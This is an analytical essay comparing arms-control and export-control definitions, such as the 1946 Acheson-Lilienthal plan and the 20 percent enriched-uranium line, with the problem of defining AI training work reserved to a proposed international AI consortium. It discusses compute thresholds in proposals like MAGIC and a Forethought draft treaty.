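# Arms control lists and thresholds as models for defining AI work reserved to an international consortium

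## What an exclusive AI consortium would have to define

An exclusive AI consortium would be an international body with the sole right to train the most advanced artificial intelligence. Governments would set it up by treaty, support it jointly, and forbid everyone else under their jurisdiction from doing the same work. No such body exists, but researchers have proposed several versions since 2023, mostly because they fear that companies or countries racing one another will build systems nobody can control.

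A reserved activity is work that only the consortium may do and that the law forbids to everyone else. Such a ban depends heavily on how the activity is defined. A company's engineers must be able to tell before they start a job whether it is reserved, and an inspector from another country, who probably trusts them very little, must be able to reach the same answer. No law or treaty yet defines reserved AI work. But since the 1940s governments have written many similar definitions for arms control (agreements that limit weapons) and export control (laws that require a government's permission before certain goods leave the country). These definitions cover uranium, missiles, poisons, computers and software, and they provide decades of evidence about how well a definition works once people have a reason to get around it.

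### How developers make a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds data to the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it, or train it further.

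All that nudging takes arithmetic. The total number of operations is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The work happens on specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, and each chip has a speed in FLOP per second. It is easy to mix up the speed of a chip with the total for a training run, especially since governments have used both as legal limits. The relation between them is simple:

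$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of chips, $s$ the rated speed of each, $u$ the share of that speed that the chips reach in practice, and $t$ the time in seconds. A thousand chips rated at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and running at 40 percent of that rate would take 29 days to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP. One chip would take almost 80 years. Anyone who trains a very large model therefore needs a building full of chips, which is hard to hide.

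The first large training run usually produces a model that is good at predicting text and little else. Developers then post-train the model on worked examples, human ratings, or problems whose answers a program can check. Much of the usefulness of a chatbot or coding agent comes from this stage. A rule about "training runs" has to specify whether post-training counts towards the total, and whose total it counts towards when one company post-trains another company's model.

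### Two proposals for a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the simplest version of the idea, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models with more than a set amount of compute. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, though the paper concedes that the term has no agreed definition. The paper proposes controlling training because, if a model can gain dangerous abilities during training, testing the finished model comes too late, and someone must be able to stop the run.

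Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Signatory states would require them to block any training run above the limit, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest $10^{24}$ FLOP as a figure that suited the leading models of 2023. In a footnote they sketch a version with two limits. Developers would have to report runs above the lower limit and accept monitoring and regular audits, while states would prohibit runs above the higher one by default. To make the moratorium last, member states would then control the chips themselves. They might keep a directory of chips, and they would refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stay outside the agreement or break it.

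This scheme uses compute as a proxy for danger because regulators can measure compute but not the danger itself. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit would let increasingly capable models through. They propose lowering the limit over time but do not say by how much, on what evidence, or by whose vote.

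They also expect most AI work to go on as before. Narrow systems, which do one kind of job, would stay unrestricted, and Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples. A compute limit would allow this only as long as narrow systems stay small, because the number of operations doesn't show what a model is for. The limit would ban a very large model for protein structures but allow a compact general-purpose one.

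The paper explicitly leaves aside "the specific legislative strategies and rules" that a ban would need. That is reasonable in a short vision paper, but the paper also defines the reserved activity inconsistently. It first reserves research beyond a certain level of *capability* to the consortium, then two sentences later reserves training above a certain level of *compute*. Scientists who leave would be under contract not to join "similar AI projects", so someone would have to decide what counts as similar. *Taking control* (2023), a restatement of the plan from the same month, pairs the consortium with a global cap on compute and gives it an exclusive mandate for "critical Frontier AI research", which, read literally, could include two people working out ideas at a whiteboard.

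The second proposal is more concrete. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. The aim is at least a short-term monopoly, so that the project can slow down or pause at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

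It does include a draft treaty in plain English, though, so readers can check the wording. The summary, a table and the draft treaty each define the reserved activity differently. In the summary, members ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the table, they agree to stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", meaning research on AI itself. The draft treaty instead lets members train above $10^{27}$ FLOP if the project approves and if they accept oversight to verify that the model does not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Suppose a company plans to train a weather model with $10^{28}$ FLOP. The run might well break the first rule but would comply with the second, and under the third the company could apply for approval.

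The draft also defines AGI, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system meets this definition. That decision would set the deadline for replacing the treaty, which is an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Training is limited instead by the compute figure, which the project may change as it learns more. Changing the figure is not among the decisions the draft lists as needing a two-thirds majority, so it would take only a simple majority of votes. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could therefore change the figure on its own.

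The two figures, $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$, are 27 months apart but differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because a compute limit can serve two purposes. A limit meant to mark the most advanced models has to rise as developers build bigger ones, while one meant to mark models above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve. Hausenloy and colleagues chose their starting figure for the first purpose and want to adjust it for the second. Existing AI laws with compute thresholds and the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have to choose between the same purposes.

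Some multinational projects don't need to define which AI work is reserved to them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to build competitive models of their own, and it doesn't call for banning anyone else from training models.

No government appears to have taken up the idea of an exclusive consortium by early December 2026. The closest official proposal is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which 22 leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would regulate AI but leave training with its current developers. So would the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*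 (2026), which commits to a common framework for evaluation and risk management. Even this may be too much for Washington. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council in September against any drift "toward global governance". Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, now argues for a prohibition. His *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot. A prohibition would also have to define the work it covers.

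### What a rule covers and what it demands

Arms control and export control rely largely on control lists, which are published lists of items or substances that an agreement or law regulates. An entry can identify what it covers in several ways, and many entries use more than one.

- By name. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ricin, and anyone who has ricin knows that the entry applies. A new poison stays off the list until somebody adds it.
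- By family. A generic entry defines a group by its shared structure. The same convention covers sarin through a description of the chemical skeleton that sarin has in common with a great many relatives, including some that nobody has ever made.
- By number. A control parameter is a measurable quantity whose value decides whether the controls apply. The strictest missile controls, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, start with missiles that can carry a warhead of 500 kilograms or more further than 300 kilometres. Both compute limits above are rules by number.
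- By purpose. Under the convention's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Export laws contain a relative of this test. It brings a part or accessory under control if the maker "specially designed" it for a controlled item.
- By user. Suppliers can ask the buyer for written promises about who will use the goods and for what. A catch-all control goes further and covers items on no list at all when their expected use or user is of concern.

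An exclusive consortium restricts AI work according to who does it. A training run that is lawful inside the consortium would be illegal outside it, even with the same chips and data. But the rule first needs a separate test to determine which training runs it covers, and both proposals use a numerical threshold.

The consortium would also have to define what the rule demands. A ban forbids the activity, while a licence permits it case by case, once an authority has reviewed the application. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their missile exports, stresses that export licences "are not bans". A declaration demands less than a licence, since people only have to report what they are doing, perhaps with inspections to check the report. In the MAGIC footnote, the lower limit triggers a declaration with audits and the higher one triggers a ban. The Forethought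 draft treaty uses a licence.

The more a line restricts, the more accurately it has to be drawn. If a reporting threshold is too low, some firms file unnecessary reports. If a ban starts too low, it stops legitimate research, and if it starts too high, dangerous work continues legally. Many of the best-known lines in arms control trigger only a licence or a declaration, so they have not had to be as accurate as a consortium's would. This is a reason for some caution in borrowing from them.

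### Treaties and supplier regimes

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty, takes on obligations under international law. It must pass national laws to implement them and admit inspectors from an international organisation. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), by contrast, describes itself as an "informal political understanding" that imposes no legally binding obligations. According to its pamphlet, it has 35 members. They apply common guidelines to an agreed list of equipment, software and technology, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

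The Wassenaar Arrangement does the same for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Its members settle the lists by consensus, on what the World Trade Organization (WTO) calls a "politically binding basis", and then apply them through their own export controls, a step the Arrangement leaves to "national discretion". The two kinds of agreement overlap in membership. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, participating states must belong to, or act in line with, agreements that include the Chemical Weapons Convention and the missile regime.

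Once a member of a political arrangement has written the common list into its national law, a company that ships a listed item without a licence commits an offence. But the arrangement does not legally bind the member's government. If the government grants a licence that the other members dislike, they can do little more than complain.

A further difficulty is that supplier regimes restrict what their members send abroad but do not stop them from building missiles or fast computers at home. A consortium would need its members, including those with the strongest AI industries, to give up the reserved activity on their own soil, which no informal understanding among exporters has ever had to achieve. The Chemical Weapons Convention does apply within its members' own territory, but it forbids chemical weapons to everybody and does not allow any privileged body to keep making them. The closest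 precedent for reserving dangerous work to a single international body is the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, a plan for atomic energy that states never put into force.

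## The 1946 plan to reserve dangerous atomic work

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the technical problem to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, was their chairman. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from General Electric, Monsanto and New Jersey Bell. By March they had finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run all dangerous atomic work worldwide, and that nations should keep the rest. Atomic Archive's *The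 Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the text, in which they are unusually frank about how hard it was to separate the dangerous work from the rest.

### How the consultants drew the line

A fission bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits throws out neutrons that split others, and uranium is the only natural material that can sustain one. If clay or iron could do the same, the consultants wrote, the problem would be vastly harder. Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction alone, but anyone with a fair amount of uranium can use it to turn thorium into an explosive. The consultants therefore proposed controlling thorium as well, to compensate for any uranium that escaped control. They wanted arrangements that would stay valid for a decade or two.

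The Acheson-Lilienthal report also predicted that the sun's fusion reactions could not be sustained on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, control of uranium would have covered it as well.

The consultants identified three problems that anybody who wants a bomb has to solve: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon out of it. (Uranium-235 is the rare form of uranium that bombs use.) They considered an activity dangerous if it solved any one of these problems, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations". A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous, although a mine alone can't produce a bomb. They were willing to ignore amounts of material or rates of production that were small compared with what a weapon requires.

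| Activity | Class | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235 | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority |
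| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Safe | Anyone |
| Running small research reactors on "denatured" fuel | Safe | Nations, under licence |
| Running large power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | Nations, under licence and closer supervision |

The consultants considered giving the Authority all of this and decided against it. They thought a total monopoly would be hard to live under and might eventually erode support for the scheme. They also thought it would leave the Authority's experts with too few people outside to talk to. In a covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) praised this restraint on his committee's behalf.

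The safe work depended on the dangerous work, though. Licensed power reactors would burn fuel that only the Authority's plants could make, and those plants would also produce usable energy. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so if atomic power grew large, the Authority would run roughly half of it.

### Why own the plants instead of inspecting them

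The consultants unanimously gave up their first idea, which was to let nations run their own plants, have them promise not to build bombs, and send inspectors to check. Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps, so an inspector at a plutonium plant would have to judge what its owner intends to do with the product.

They also doubted that anyone could staff such an agency. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium as a gas. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Good physicists would not want the job, and an inspector cannot look for a process he has never heard of. The worst problem was the rivalry between nations, because a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first.

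If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is itself a violation from the day it opens, and nobody has to find out what the ore is for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". MAGIC's compute limit works the same way, since a training run above it would be illegal whatever the model was for.

A rule like this works only if outsiders can detect the forbidden work. The consultants admitted that a determined government could hide a particular operation with camouflage or at a remote site, but they relied on the whole effort, from mine to bomb, which they thought was too large to conceal. They also kept some inspection: worldwide surveys for ore, visits to licensed reactors, and a procedure for a body such as the International Court to ask a country to open a suspected plant. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history for the US Congress, two members of Acheson's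 committee thought the draft played down inspection too much: the chemist James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project.

### Denaturing

Every reactor the plan classed as safe relied on denaturing. Manufacturers denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable but leaves it useful as fuel. Denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium means adding another isotope of the same element, which spoils it as an explosive but leaves it usable in a reactor. Because the isotopes have the same chemistry, ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. Separating them takes a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium during the war, though it could be smaller.

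The consultants considered both denaturing and quantity. They would treat an installation as safe if its material was denatured and there was too little of it for a bomb, as long as the installation did not make much bomb material. If the material met only one of these two conditions, the installation might still count as safe with some supervision. They called an installation dangerous if it used or made large amounts of material that was not, or not necessarily, denatured.

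Power reactors fell between safe and dangerous work. The reactors the consultants had in mind, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, would each hold enough fuel for a few bombs, so their safety depended on denaturing. A government that took the fuel would have to shut the reactor down, clean out the radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The consultants thought this might take two or three years. They also wanted the Authority to review each design, so that nobody could secretly add uranium or thorium to the reactor and breed new explosive.

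They already had doubts in March. They wrote that denatured material was unsuitable for bombs "as the art now stands", but that developments that did not seem impossible in principle might change that. Outsiders couldn't judge how likely this was, because the technical facts were secret. Time magazine nevertheless called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan.

On 9 April, twelve days after releasing the report, the government published a clarification by twelve scientists whom Groves had called together. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, were among the five consultants. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the scientists conceded that denaturing would not always prevent a weapon, though it would make one much less effective. They estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant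 number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plants already existed. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They still expected denaturing to help, and pointed out that the report had never proposed to rely on it alone.

This affected some of the activities classed as safe more than others. Tracers did not need denaturing, and small reactors held and made too little material to matter. Power reactors were left with supervision as their only safeguard. Their margin of one to three years now depended on governments having no access to enrichment plants, and the plan classed enrichment as dangerous. A licensed power reactor was therefore safe only while the Authority's monopoly held. If a country seized or secretly built an enrichment plant, its power reactors would become a source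 of bomb material within months.

Officials soon lost confidence in denaturing. Wu reports that Bernard Baruch, who took the American plan to the United Nations that summer, said it had inspired false hopes. The UN commission that debated the plan would allow nations to use denatured material only if somebody showed that the process worked, and Wu found in 1972 that nobody yet had. The consultants had hoped that the heavier isotopes that build up in a power reactor would make plutonium unsuitable for weapons, but Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) explains that they do not reliably do so. Uranium was more promising. The United States later set an enrichment limit of 20 percent for uranium exports, and Brown and Glaser trace the history of this boundary in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*.

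### Moving work across the line

The consultants wrote that the line "will not stay fixed", and that an agency would deserve confidence only if it was qualified to keep re-examining it. They expected the line to shift in either direction. For example, the plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used vast amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, but warned that it was "not a law of nature". Engineers did later build gas centrifuges that enrich uranium in much smaller buildings with far less electricity.

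The rules could be updated only after someone noticed such a change, which was another reason to have the Authority run plants and do research. The consultants wanted it to study even atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn if some new material became dangerous. Because only the Authority could lawfully do such research, outsiders would have struggled to check its judgement about what else to reserve, and it would have had great influence over its own powers. The consultants did want outside experts to take part in the dangerous work, partly to keep the organisation from becoming inbred.

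The consultants left open how the line between dangerous and safe activities would be changed. The charter would define the clear cases on each side, but they thought that writing rules for the cases in between and for later changes would be among the hardest problems. Some decisions might need the approval of individual nations, some might go to a UN organ such as the Security Council, and the Authority might settle others itself, but the consultants did not specify which. The choice matters because any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed a change sent there that hurt its own industry.

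Reclassifying an activity as safe would be fairly easy, since it gives people permission to do something new. Reclassifying one as dangerous would be harder, because the Authority would have to take working plants away from their owners. The consultants asked how it might do so but gave no answer. They did give the Authority some leverage by having it lease denatured fuel instead of selling it. Power reactors need new fuel from time to time, so the Authority could have stopped supplying a design that turned out to be dangerous.

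### What the Baruch Plan changed, and why the talks failed

Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen partly because Congress trusted him, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The plan kept most of the consultants' division between reserved and national work but changed it for mining. Wu describes how a mining engineer on Baruch's staff doubted that an international body could manage all the sources of ore, and how mining executives lobbied against the attempt. One of Baruch's deputies objected that countries where uranium was a by-product of other mining would never give up the mines. Baruch proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a deliberately looser word than ownership. The Authority would own all the uranium and thorium mined, but nations could keep running mines under its control. This was easier for mining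 countries to accept, but it gave up the "red light", because once national mines were legal, inspectors would again have to find out whether a lawful mine was diverting ore.

Baruch's other changes concerned enforcement. He wanted the Security Council to impose fixed punishments for violations, with no country able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that nations first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up a system of control. He also rejected any weakening of the veto.

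The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The two sides disagreed over international ownership and inspection, not over where to draw the line between dangerous and safe work. A technical committee of the commission found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, although the Soviet member called its conclusions hypothetical because they rested on limited information. Ten of the commission's twelve members endorsed its first report, which was largely based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He objected to any outside body owning plants on Soviet soil, and this objection would have applied wherever the consultants drew the boundary. He rejected the proposed inspections on similar grounds.

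The consultants had written from the start that the order and timing of the American handover might decide whether nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it could work. Better terms might not have done much to win Soviet agreement. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

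The talks collapsed before anyone tried the line in practice, so the evidence against it comes mainly from later discoveries. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that by the 1950s prospectors had found uranium to be more abundant than the consultants believed, which made control of the mines unworkable. This and the trouble over plutonium undermined the plan at both the mine and the power reactor, within roughly the decade or two that the consultants had hoped it would last. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, got a narrower job of regulation and oversight. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that today's rules let states enrich uranium and separate plutonium in their own plants, with inspectors to catch any diversion, which is the arrangement the consultants had rejected.

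## The 20 percent line for enriched uranium

Once countries could run their own enrichment plants, inspectors and exporters needed a way to tell reactor fuel from bomb material. They settled on a single measure, the share of uranium-235, and for most purposes a single threshold, 20 percent. Uranium below 20 percent is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). LEU above 5 or 10 percent is also called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Physicists and the nuclear industry now disagree about whether HALEU belongs on the safe side of the line, and governments have put billions of dollars into producing it.

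### Enrichment and critical mass

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium is typically above 90 percent. Modern plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which drive the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in cascades. A cascade splits the incoming uranium into an enriched product and a much larger leftover stream, called tails, which still contains a little uranium-235.

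A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one neutron from each split nucleus splits another. Some neutrons escape through the surface, and uranium-238 absorbs others. At lower enrichment, fewer neutrons hit a uranium-235 nucleus before they escape or are absorbed, so sustaining the reaction takes a bigger lump, which has less surface for its volume and loses fewer neutrons. The critical mass, the smallest amount that can keep a reaction going, therefore grows as enrichment falls. *Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233* (Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues, 1998) gives a critical mass of about 48 kilograms for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 and about 750 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment. Below 5.4 percent, no amount of uranium can keep the reaction going.

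Between those points the curve climbs smoothly, with no break at 20 percent. Forsberg and colleagues, who worked at three US weapons and nuclear laboratories, write that "weapons physics does not create a clear defining line". They say a country with enough experience could in theory make a weapon from LEU, but that weapon designers thought it impracticable. The 20 percent line is a technical and political judgement about when making a weapon becomes impracticable enough.

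### The Hafstad memorandum

Brown and Glaser trace that judgement to 1954. President Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful use, and the United States wanted to export small research reactors, partly so that its companies could sell power reactors later. A policy directive that August required the fuel to be "of less than weapons grade". Nobody had officially defined weapons grade, so Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had to do it.

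Hafstad had information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that uranium at 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and judged it safe in any quantity. From 10 to 20 percent, Hafstad considered uranium insignificant for weapons only if the total held by any one country stayed below a cap:

$$M = \frac{2}{C^{1.7}} \text{ kilograms}$$

$M$ is the total mass of uranium and $C$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in it. The cap comes to about 100 kilograms at 10 percent enrichment and 31 kilograms at 20 percent. Hafstad meant the cap to keep each country from having enough material for a single explosion equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. He added that even at the cap, making a weapon would take "the utmost ingenuity".

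The original rule therefore had two variables, and 20 percent was acceptable only with the cap. Reactor cost seems to be why the limit was set at 20 percent when 10 percent was safe without any cap. American research reactors ran on 93 percent fuel. Switching to 20 percent would require only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235, which Hafstad thought no great sacrifice in cost or usefulness. Brown and Glaser conclude that the limit was a compromise between reactor performance and the risk of weapons, with the cap to offset the extra risk.

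The cap did not last once customers began buying reactors. Hafstad had expected most of them to want very low-power reactors, many of which could run on 10 percent fuel. American vendors instead sold several reactors of around 5 megawatts, whose cores alone held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent. With fresh fuel for the next load and spent fuel on site, a single reactor could exceed a whole country's allowance. Germany and Japan were soon building more than one research facility each.

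In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit for exports as well and began shipping weapon-grade fuel. Hafstad's formula would have allowed each country about 2 kilograms of it. Exports reached almost 2.7 tons in 1967 alone and almost 18 tons in total by 1978. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay*, the Soviet Union did much the same, and the two together supplied about forty countries without nuclear weapons, using research reactors to win allies.

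India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led the exporters to revive the 20 percent limit for new reactors and the United States to start a programme in 1978 to move existing reactors off HEU, but nobody revived the cap. By 1980 an international study was describing enrichment of 20 percent or less as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use, a claim Hafstad had never made about 20 percent alone.

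American domestic rules also dropped the quantity condition. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission commissioned a new study in the mid-1960s and ended up exempting uranium enriched to less than 20 percent from its security rules, whatever the quantity. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted the same limit in 1979. The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that HALEU was too rare to worry about. Research reactors held little of it, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry panel that shaped the Atomic Energy Commission's views also expected reactors to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material, so the extra risk from HALEU would have looked small. The expected shift to plutonium never happened, but the exemption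 remained in place.

### How much work is left at 20 percent

A country that has LEU and an enrichment plant can enrich the uranium further. To see how much protection a limit gives against that, one has to know how much of the work is already behind it. Engineers measure the work in separative work units (SWU):

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

$P$, $W$ and $F$ are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. The function $V$ is a bookkeeping device that gives a higher value to purer mixtures. Since no uranium disappears along the way, the amount of feed follows from the enrichments:

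$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}, \qquad W = F - P$$

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent U-235 takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium (0.711 percent U-235) and about 193 separative work units (SWU), assuming tails of 0.3 percent. About 174 SWU, or 90 percent of the total, are used in enriching the uranium to 20 percent. This first stage must produce 4.55 kilograms, because a second run needs that much to make the final kilogram and leaves the rest as tails.

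The table gives the same calculation for other starting points. The last column is for a hypothetical plant that performs 5,000 SWU a year and has to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU a "significant quantity", meaning roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive.

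| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kilogram at 90 percent | Share of the work already done | Days to finish a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 | 0 percent | 391 |
| 3.67 percent | 27 | 64 percent | 140 |
| 5 percent | 19 | 71 percent | 113 |
| 10 percent | 9.2 | 83 percent | 67 |
| 20 percent | 4.6 | 90 percent | 37 |
| 60 percent | 1.5 | 98 percent | 9 |

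The times are too short in practice because they leave out rearranging the cascades and turning the gas into metal. The shares also shift by a few points under other assumptions about the tails. But the early steps still take most of the enrichment work, because the plant has to push so much uranium-238 through its machines. It has removed most of that uranium-238 by the time enrichment reaches 5 percent.

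As a warning line, then, 20 percent comes very late. It also gives less warning as centrifuges improve, just as a fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. A criminal group that steals 19.75 percent fuel, however, cannot do even the small amount of enrichment that remains, so what matters is whether it could use the material as it is. How much safety the line provides therefore depends on who has the material, as was also true of the denatured fuel in the 1946 plan.

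### Iran as a test

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran evidently did not think a 20 percent limit would give them enough warning. They limited Iran to 3.67 percent enrichment and a stockpile of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, and they cut the number of centrifuges. Perhaps unknowingly, they had returned to Hafstad's design of an enrichment limit with a quantity cap.

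A stock of 203 kilograms at 3.67 percent could yield less than 8 kilograms at 90 percent, well under a third of what a significant quantity requires. Iran would have had to enrich the rest from natural uranium. A plant of 5,000 SWU a year, roughly what the deal left Iran, would have needed nearly eleven months to produce the full amount, close to the target of about a year that American negotiators had wanted.

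The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran exceeded both limits in 2019 and began enriching to 60 percent in 2021. The IAEA's last estimate of the 60 percent stock is 440.9 kilograms. By the calculation above, Iran could turn that into more than ten significant quantities at 90 percent, and the imaginary plant would produce the first in nine days. The 20 percent line puts uranium at 21, 60 and 90 percent in the same category, HEU, although a country with 21 percent uranium is weeks from weapon-grade material and 90 percent uranium is already weapon-grade.

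Estimating warning time also requires knowing how much uranium there is. The figure of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location. One day before the attack, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under threat of attack, but that it remains committed to resuming safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring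 can't proceed* (2026). Choosing a different percentage would not help much, because a 5 percent limit is as hard to check as a 20 percent limit if inspectors can't get in.

### What the law attaches to the line

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit uranium enrichment, at 20 percent or any other level. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material, and the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Such a country could enrich uranium to 90 percent under inspection, for example to fuel submarines, without exceeding any limit in the treaty. Other governments might well conclude that it wanted a bomb, but they would have to base a claim that it had broken the treaty on its purpose, not on the enrichment level alone.

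The 20 percent line gets its legal force elsewhere, usually by determining how strictly a rule applies. The IAEA classes LEU as "indirect use" material and HEU as "direct use" material, which someone could make into an explosive without enriching it further or transmuting it in a reactor. The classification affects how often inspectors check. Their traditional goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for fresh HEU and within a year for fresh LEU. Brown and Glaser point out that this treatment of everything below 20 percent isn't entirely consistent with Hafstad's analysis, which held that 31 kilograms at 20 percent might be just enough for a weapon.

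Rules against theft also use the 20 percent line, and add a second one at 10 percent. The 1993 version of the IAEA's physical protection guidance, which Forsberg and colleagues reproduce, sorts fresh uranium into three categories by enrichment and the amount of uranium-235 it contains.

| Enrichment | Category I (strictest) | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent or more | 5 kilograms or more | Between 1 and 5 kilograms | Between 15 grams and 1 kilogram |
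| From 10 to just under 20 percent | Never | 10 kilograms or more | Under 10 kilograms |
| Above natural, under 10 percent | Never | Never | 10 kilograms or more |

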